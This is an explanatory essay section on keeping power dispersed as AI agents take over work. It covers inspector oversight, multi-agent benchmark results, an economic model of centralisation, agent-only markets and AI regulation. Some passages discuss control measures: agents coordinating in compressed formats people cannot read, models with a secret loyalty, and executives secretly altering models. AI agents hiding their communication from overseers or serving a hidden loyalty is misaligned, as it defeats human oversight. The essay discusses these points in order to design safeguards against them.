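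### Who checks the inspector?

Every design that opens agents to inspection gives someone the job of inspecting them. An inspector who can read everything and block any agent has the kind of power the design was meant to prevent, but a weak inspector will miss abuses.

Letting the owner or the platform company create its own inspector doesn't solve this. Stanger describes how Facebook set up its Oversight Board in 2020 to review content decisions, with funding that eventually exceeded $200 million. In January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg ended fact-checking and rewrote the rules on speech without consulting the board. Stanger argues that when a company sets up a body to oversee it, the company also controls that body's remit and how long it lasts.

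An independent inspector needs its own money and legal authority, but these also make it harder to restrain. An audit office that can search all of a ministry's payments could look for payments to the minister's relatives, or find out which journalists receive disability benefits. Removing that access would protect the journalists' privacy but also shield the minister from scrutiny.

A better check is to have a court oversee the audit office's searches. The office would sign each search and state its purpose, and any search for a named person would need the court's approval. The record of searches would go straight to the court so that the audit office couldn't delete entries it wanted to hide. The court would need to know only what the auditors had looked for, not what they had found, so it could restrain them without collecting everyone's data itself.

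## What do the constraints cost, and who is adopting them?

A separate approving agent, three log keepers and a court that oversees searches all slow a ministry down and add to its expenses. A ministry has no competitors, so it can accept some delay and expense. A company losing customers to a faster rival, or an army preparing for war, has a strong reason to drop any limit that makes its agents slower or weaker.

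### Cheap limits and expensive ones

Restricting agents' permissions can interfere very little with their work if the permissions depend on the task. *SkillScope* (2026) examined agent skills, which are reusable packages of instructions and code, and found 249 tasks in which a skill took actions the task didn't need. Deleting those actions broke a lot of legitimate work, because other tasks sometimes need them. When the software instead allowed each action only if the current task needed it, the number of tasks with excessive actions fell from 249 to 27, and agents could still complete all 249.

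Rules on where information may go are more expensive. In Microsoft's tests, agents completed far fewer banking tasks with them than without.

Keeping agents' messages readable could also become a competitive disadvantage. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* notes that agents may plan and coordinate more efficiently in compressed formats that people can't read, so a company that insists on readable logs may have slower agents than a competitor that doesn't.

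### One agent or several

Dividing work among agents has drawbacks even when their permissions are unrestricted. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared five ways of organising agents on six sets of tasks. Every arrangement had the same tools, instructions and computing budget, and the tests used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table shows the averages. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models read and write.

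| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Rounds of reasoning per task | Success per token (single agent = 100) | Error spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A single agent | 46.6% | 7.2 | 100 | 1.0 |
| Independent agents, whose answers are simply joined together | 37.0% | 11.4 | 63 | 17.2 |
| Decentralised agents, who debate with one another | 47.7% | 26.1 | 35 | 7.8 |
| Centralised agents, under an orchestrator | 46.3% | 27.7 | 32 | 4.4 |
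| A hybrid, with an orchestrator and some direct contact | 45.2% | 44.3 | 20 | 5.1 |

The last column shows an estimate of how much extra work the agents' failures to coordinate created. Independent agents failed 63% of their tasks, compared with 53% for a single agent, so their score of 17.2 doesn't mean they gave 17 times as many wrong answers. The orchestrator kept errors from spreading by checking the agents' work before combining it.

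On average, then, a well-organised team did about as well as a single agent but got only about a third as much success from each token. The averages hide large differences between tasks:

| Task | Single agent | Centralised | Decentralised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | 63.1% | 60.9% |
| Ordinary office work | 62.9% | 62.1% | 66.4% |
| Web research | 31.8% | 31.9% | 34.7% |
| Repairing software | 52.2% | 50.6% | 49.4% |
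| Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | 28.2% | 33.2% |

In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another read company filings and a third looked at operations. The steps in the Minecraft tasks had to be done in order. To build a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone and made the wall. A team assigned one agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, and used much of its budget on messages.

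Teams also helped less where a single agent was already good, and adding agents tended to make results worse once a single agent completed more than about 45% of a set of tasks. Of the patterns Kim and colleagues found, this one held up best in their statistical checks. This is a problem for proponents of divided networks, because better models will pass that threshold on more and more tasks.

Studies from 2026 mostly agree that single agents do at least as well as teams. In *Decentralized Multi-Agent Coordination and Communication in Shared Codebases* (2026), the best team of Claude Opus 4.8 agents completed 77% of programming tasks whose parts complemented each other, 9 percentage points less than a single agent, at 1.39 times the cost. When the parts conflicted, the team completed 32% of tasks, 30 points less than a single agent, at 2.23 times the cost. *When Does LLM Orchestration Pay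 Off?* (2026) summarises work by Tran and Kiela, who found that single agents matched or beat several kinds of team when both could do the same amount of thinking.

Anthropic reported in 2025 that an orchestrator with helpers outperformed a single agent by 90.2% on an internal research test but used roughly 15 times as many tokens, according to *Right-Sizing LLM-Agent Decomposition in VAT Determination* (2026). *Scaling Behavior of Single LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) found that as teams grew, performance rose and then fell, while token use increased with the square of the number of agents. For building web applications, *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) found that each agent used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight.

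Single agents sometimes use more tokens than teams. *Results and Retrospective Analysis of the CODS 2025 AssetOpsBench Challenge* (2026), which covers industrial maintenance, reports that single agents used nearly twice as many, though the two answered different kinds of questions.

### What the comparisons mean for limiting power

These results give owners little reason to put a powerful orchestrator in charge. Decentralised agents did slightly better on average than centralised ones. In a smaller test on web research, Kim and colleagues also found that a team with strong workers and a weak orchestrator did better than one with a strong orchestrator and weak workers. A ministry could therefore use a simple orchestrator with a narrow mandate without losing much. *LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Control for Skill-Based Smart Manufacturing* (2026), a study of factory control, describes the orchestrator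 as a single point of failure. In its tests, agents that dealt directly with one another solved 93% of the problems, the same share as a single agent.

The greater temptation is to replace the whole team with one agent that has every permission. In one comparison in *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026), separating planning from execution, as Hyland and colleagues recommend, raised the average cost of a task from $0.56 to $0.80, with at most a modest gain in success. A difference of that size would add only $240,000 a year for a ministry that makes a million payments, but a company with a billion such tasks would save $240 million by merging the roles.

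Making the agents independent of each other may reduce performance more than adding agents does. When Kim and colleagues mixed models of different strengths or from different companies under an orchestrator, the teams' task completion rate was 12.6 percentage points lower than that of teams using only the stronger model. Some of that loss must come from the weaker models in the mix. Even so, a ministry that wants an approving agent from another developer, so that one secret loyalty can't control every step, may have to accept a less capable agent.

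*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) concludes that anyone proposing several agents to serve users should have to show that they are worth having. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) considers several agents most defensible when they have different permissions, institutional owners or expertise that others can check. Those are the features that limit power, but ordinary benchmarks don't reward them. Nobody in these tests tries to pay a friend with public money, so an agent that would refuse to approve such a payment appears in the results only as overhead.

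### Why AI may favour the centre

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could run an economy well, because the knowledge it would need is scattered among millions of people. A shopkeeper knows which customers come in for peppermint ice cream, and a haulier knows which lorries are driving home half empty. Much of this knowledge is hard to write down, and some of it is out of date by the time it reaches the planner. Human planners couldn't absorb it all even if it did reach them.

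Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI weakens both obstacles by turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy and send, and by letting head office process far more data at once. The chapter is part of a volume from the National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation.

Their model is like a café chain with a head office and two managers. A café's owner can keep running it if head office and the manager fall out, so the owner has more reason to put effort into it. If only the manager can know the neighbourhood's tastes, the chain does better when the manager owns the café, because head office can't do anything useful with the ovens without that knowledge.

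Once that knowledge can travel, the answer depends on two numbers. The first, λ, is how many times more valuable effort becomes when head office directs both cafés together. The second, α, is the share of the value of a manager's effort that the manager could achieve without head office. Central ownership is certain to be more efficient when

λ > 1 + 3α

If managers could achieve a fifth of the value on their own (α = 0.2), coordination would have to make their effort more than 1.6 times as valuable.

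A larger chain also has to consider how many cafés head office can keep track of. With N similar cafés, of which head office can handle K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and the same α, the threshold is about 12 if head office can handle only ten. It falls to 2.4 if head office can handle fifty, and to 1.2 if it can handle them all. By raising K, AI could therefore make central ownership more efficient without changing anything about the cafés.

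Retail began to centralize long before today's AI. In the 1980s the headquarters of Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and hand out free samples. Retailers with fewer than 100 employees took more than half of US retail spending in 1982 but about a quarter in 2017. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig cite research linking growing concentration to spending on information technology, but accept that past trends may not predict the effects of more powerful AI.

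They connect economic concentration to political power in three ways. Large companies can lobby more effectively. Companies whose AI systems search and summarise the news can influence what the public sees. And if AI lowers the rewards for learning, people may invest less in education, which supports democratic participation.

The café model is about ownership, whereas Kim and colleagues compared ways of organising agents under a single owner. A company could own every café and still let its agents work as equals. The model may even understate the tendency towards central ownership, because its main argument for local owners is that ownership motivates people. An AI agent that replaced a café manager would have no obvious reason to work harder if it owned the café.

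### What could keep decisions local

Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also set out conditions that would favour decentralisation. Some knowledge may stay hard to record, such as how to handle delicate objects, read a face or recognise a rare disease. They expect such cases to matter less as AI improves. Local decisions may also have an advantage when conditions change quickly.

Even if machines make every decision, distance and speed force some decisions to be made locally. A rover on Mars has to act by itself because signals take minutes to arrive, and a drone in combat may have only milliseconds to respond. But the space agency still owns the rover and a commander still controls the drone, so making decisions locally doesn't spread power. It can even weaken a check on the commander, such as a rule that five officials must sign an order, because there isn't time to collect the signatures.

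Power would spread further if head office's own knowledge became easy to copy. A single café with a good AI adviser might then buy ingredients and plan staffing as well as a chain does, and have less need to join one. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig accept that this can happen, but expect head office to keep its advantage where the cafés' decisions depend heavily on one another.

Finally, people can choose to keep decisions dispersed. Merger rules can keep companies apart even when combining them would be cheaper, and rights to move data can help small competitors. Laws can also require a human judge, pilot or doctor. Better technology won't remove this condition, because it doesn't depend on AI having weaknesses. But governments would have to be willing to give up some efficiency, including in their own ministries.

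### Markets for agents alone

Another proposal is to let agents trade quickly with one another but keep their market partly separate from the human economy. In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) call such a market a "sandbox economy". They classify these markets by whether someone designed them and by how easily events inside affect the world outside. They expect an unplanned market that is open to the rest of the economy, unless governments and companies intervene.

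Their main example of the danger is the 2010 "flash crash", when trading programs are thought to have caused a sudden collapse in share prices. To contain a similar failure among agents, they suggest a special currency that agents could exchange for ordinary money only at supervised points. Automatic market monitors could freeze suspicious transactions, and people would decide the hardest cases.

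Tomašev and colleagues also worry that people who can afford better agents will use them to get even richer. To counter this, the researchers propose giving each user the same amount of agent currency to bid for shared resources, such as computing time. The idea comes from the philosopher Ronald Dworkin, who considered a division fair if nobody would prefer someone else's share to their own.

Suppose 1,000 households each receive 100 credits to bid for computing time. If people can buy credits with euros, a landlord with €50,000 to spare can outbid everyone despite the equal start. If they can't, the landlord's wealth matters much less inside the market, although the researchers acknowledge that a better agent may still bid more cleverly. People who have no agent, or don't want one, are left out.

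The separation would have several costs:

- **Lost trade.** Tomašev and colleagues write that a completely sealed market "would be useless", since agents have to buy things for people and sell things to them. Every restriction on exchange prevents some deals that both sides want.
- **New institutions.** The market would need identifiers, tamper-proof records, supervisors and a way to prove that each account belongs to a different person. Otherwise one user could collect a thousand allowances.
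- **Agreement among competitors.** No company can keep the market separate alone. If one lets its agents trade freely outside, it may attract customers from those that don't.

Whoever issued the currency and ran the exchange would also hold a great deal of power. A government in that position could freeze a newspaper's credits as easily as a fraudster's. Tomašev and colleagues recommend starting with small, supervised trials, such as managing a university campus's electricity. A trial that small could show whether the market works but would put little pressure on the people running it.

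### What governments ask for

As of December 2026, official measures on AI mostly address accidents, misuse and security. They include an Australian report on networks of agents, the EU's AI Act, an accord between the White House and six companies, and several bills in the US Congress.

| Measure | Status | Networks or single models? | Main concern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian report | Guidance | Networks | Safety and security, with a short discussion of agents that gain too much influence |
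| EU AI Act | Law | Single AI systems and models | Safety and fundamental rights |
| White House accord | Voluntary | AI companies and their models | Safety and security |
| FRONTIER, MONITOR and SAFE AI Acts | Proposals | Mainly single models | Safety and security |
| AI AGENT Act | Bill | Consumers' agents and the platforms they use | Competition, and so the power of platforms |

**Australia.** The Gradient Institute wrote *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* for the Australian government. The report recommends different controls depending on how much authority the agents' owners share. Its closest discussion of the concentration of power is about agents that use their influence over a shared market or system to gain more. Its remedies include ceilings and redistribution, but it says that nobody yet has a reliable way to detect such a build-up across an open network. It also leaves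 out cases, such as the minister's, in which a human principal breaks the agreed rules. It makes no policy recommendations.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lists high-risk uses of AI, such as deciding who receives public benefits. Systems for these uses must log events automatically, and organisations that use them must keep the logs for at least six months. People must be able to oversee each system, override it and stop it. These requirements were due to begin in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them by up to 16 months for most of the listed uses.

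One of the Act's rules resembles separation of duty. Before anyone acts on a match from a remote biometric system, such as face recognition, two qualified people must confirm it separately, though national law can exempt the police and border authorities. The Act doesn't cover systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not apply to robot soldiers. Paying suppliers isn't on the high-risk list, so the logging rules probably wouldn't apply to the ministry's network.

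**The White House accord.** President Trump and AI companies signed voluntary commitments on September 29, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later. These standards could stop a chief executive from secretly changing a model, for instance by requiring separate teams to approve each stage of training, or they could cover only accidents and theft. Either way, they would bind the companies that supply AI but not the government that buys it, which could still set its own agents' permissions.

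Three major proposals in the US Congress on the most advanced AI would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). The MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside AI companies and make developers liable for unintended harm their models cause to third parties. None of the three is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft.

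Evaluators inside a company could notice that its executives were keeping a powerful model for themselves. But the Commerce Department answers to the president, and a president who wanted a company's help could hint that approval for its next model depended on that help. Requiring the regulator to publish its reasons and defend them in court would make such pressure harder to hide.
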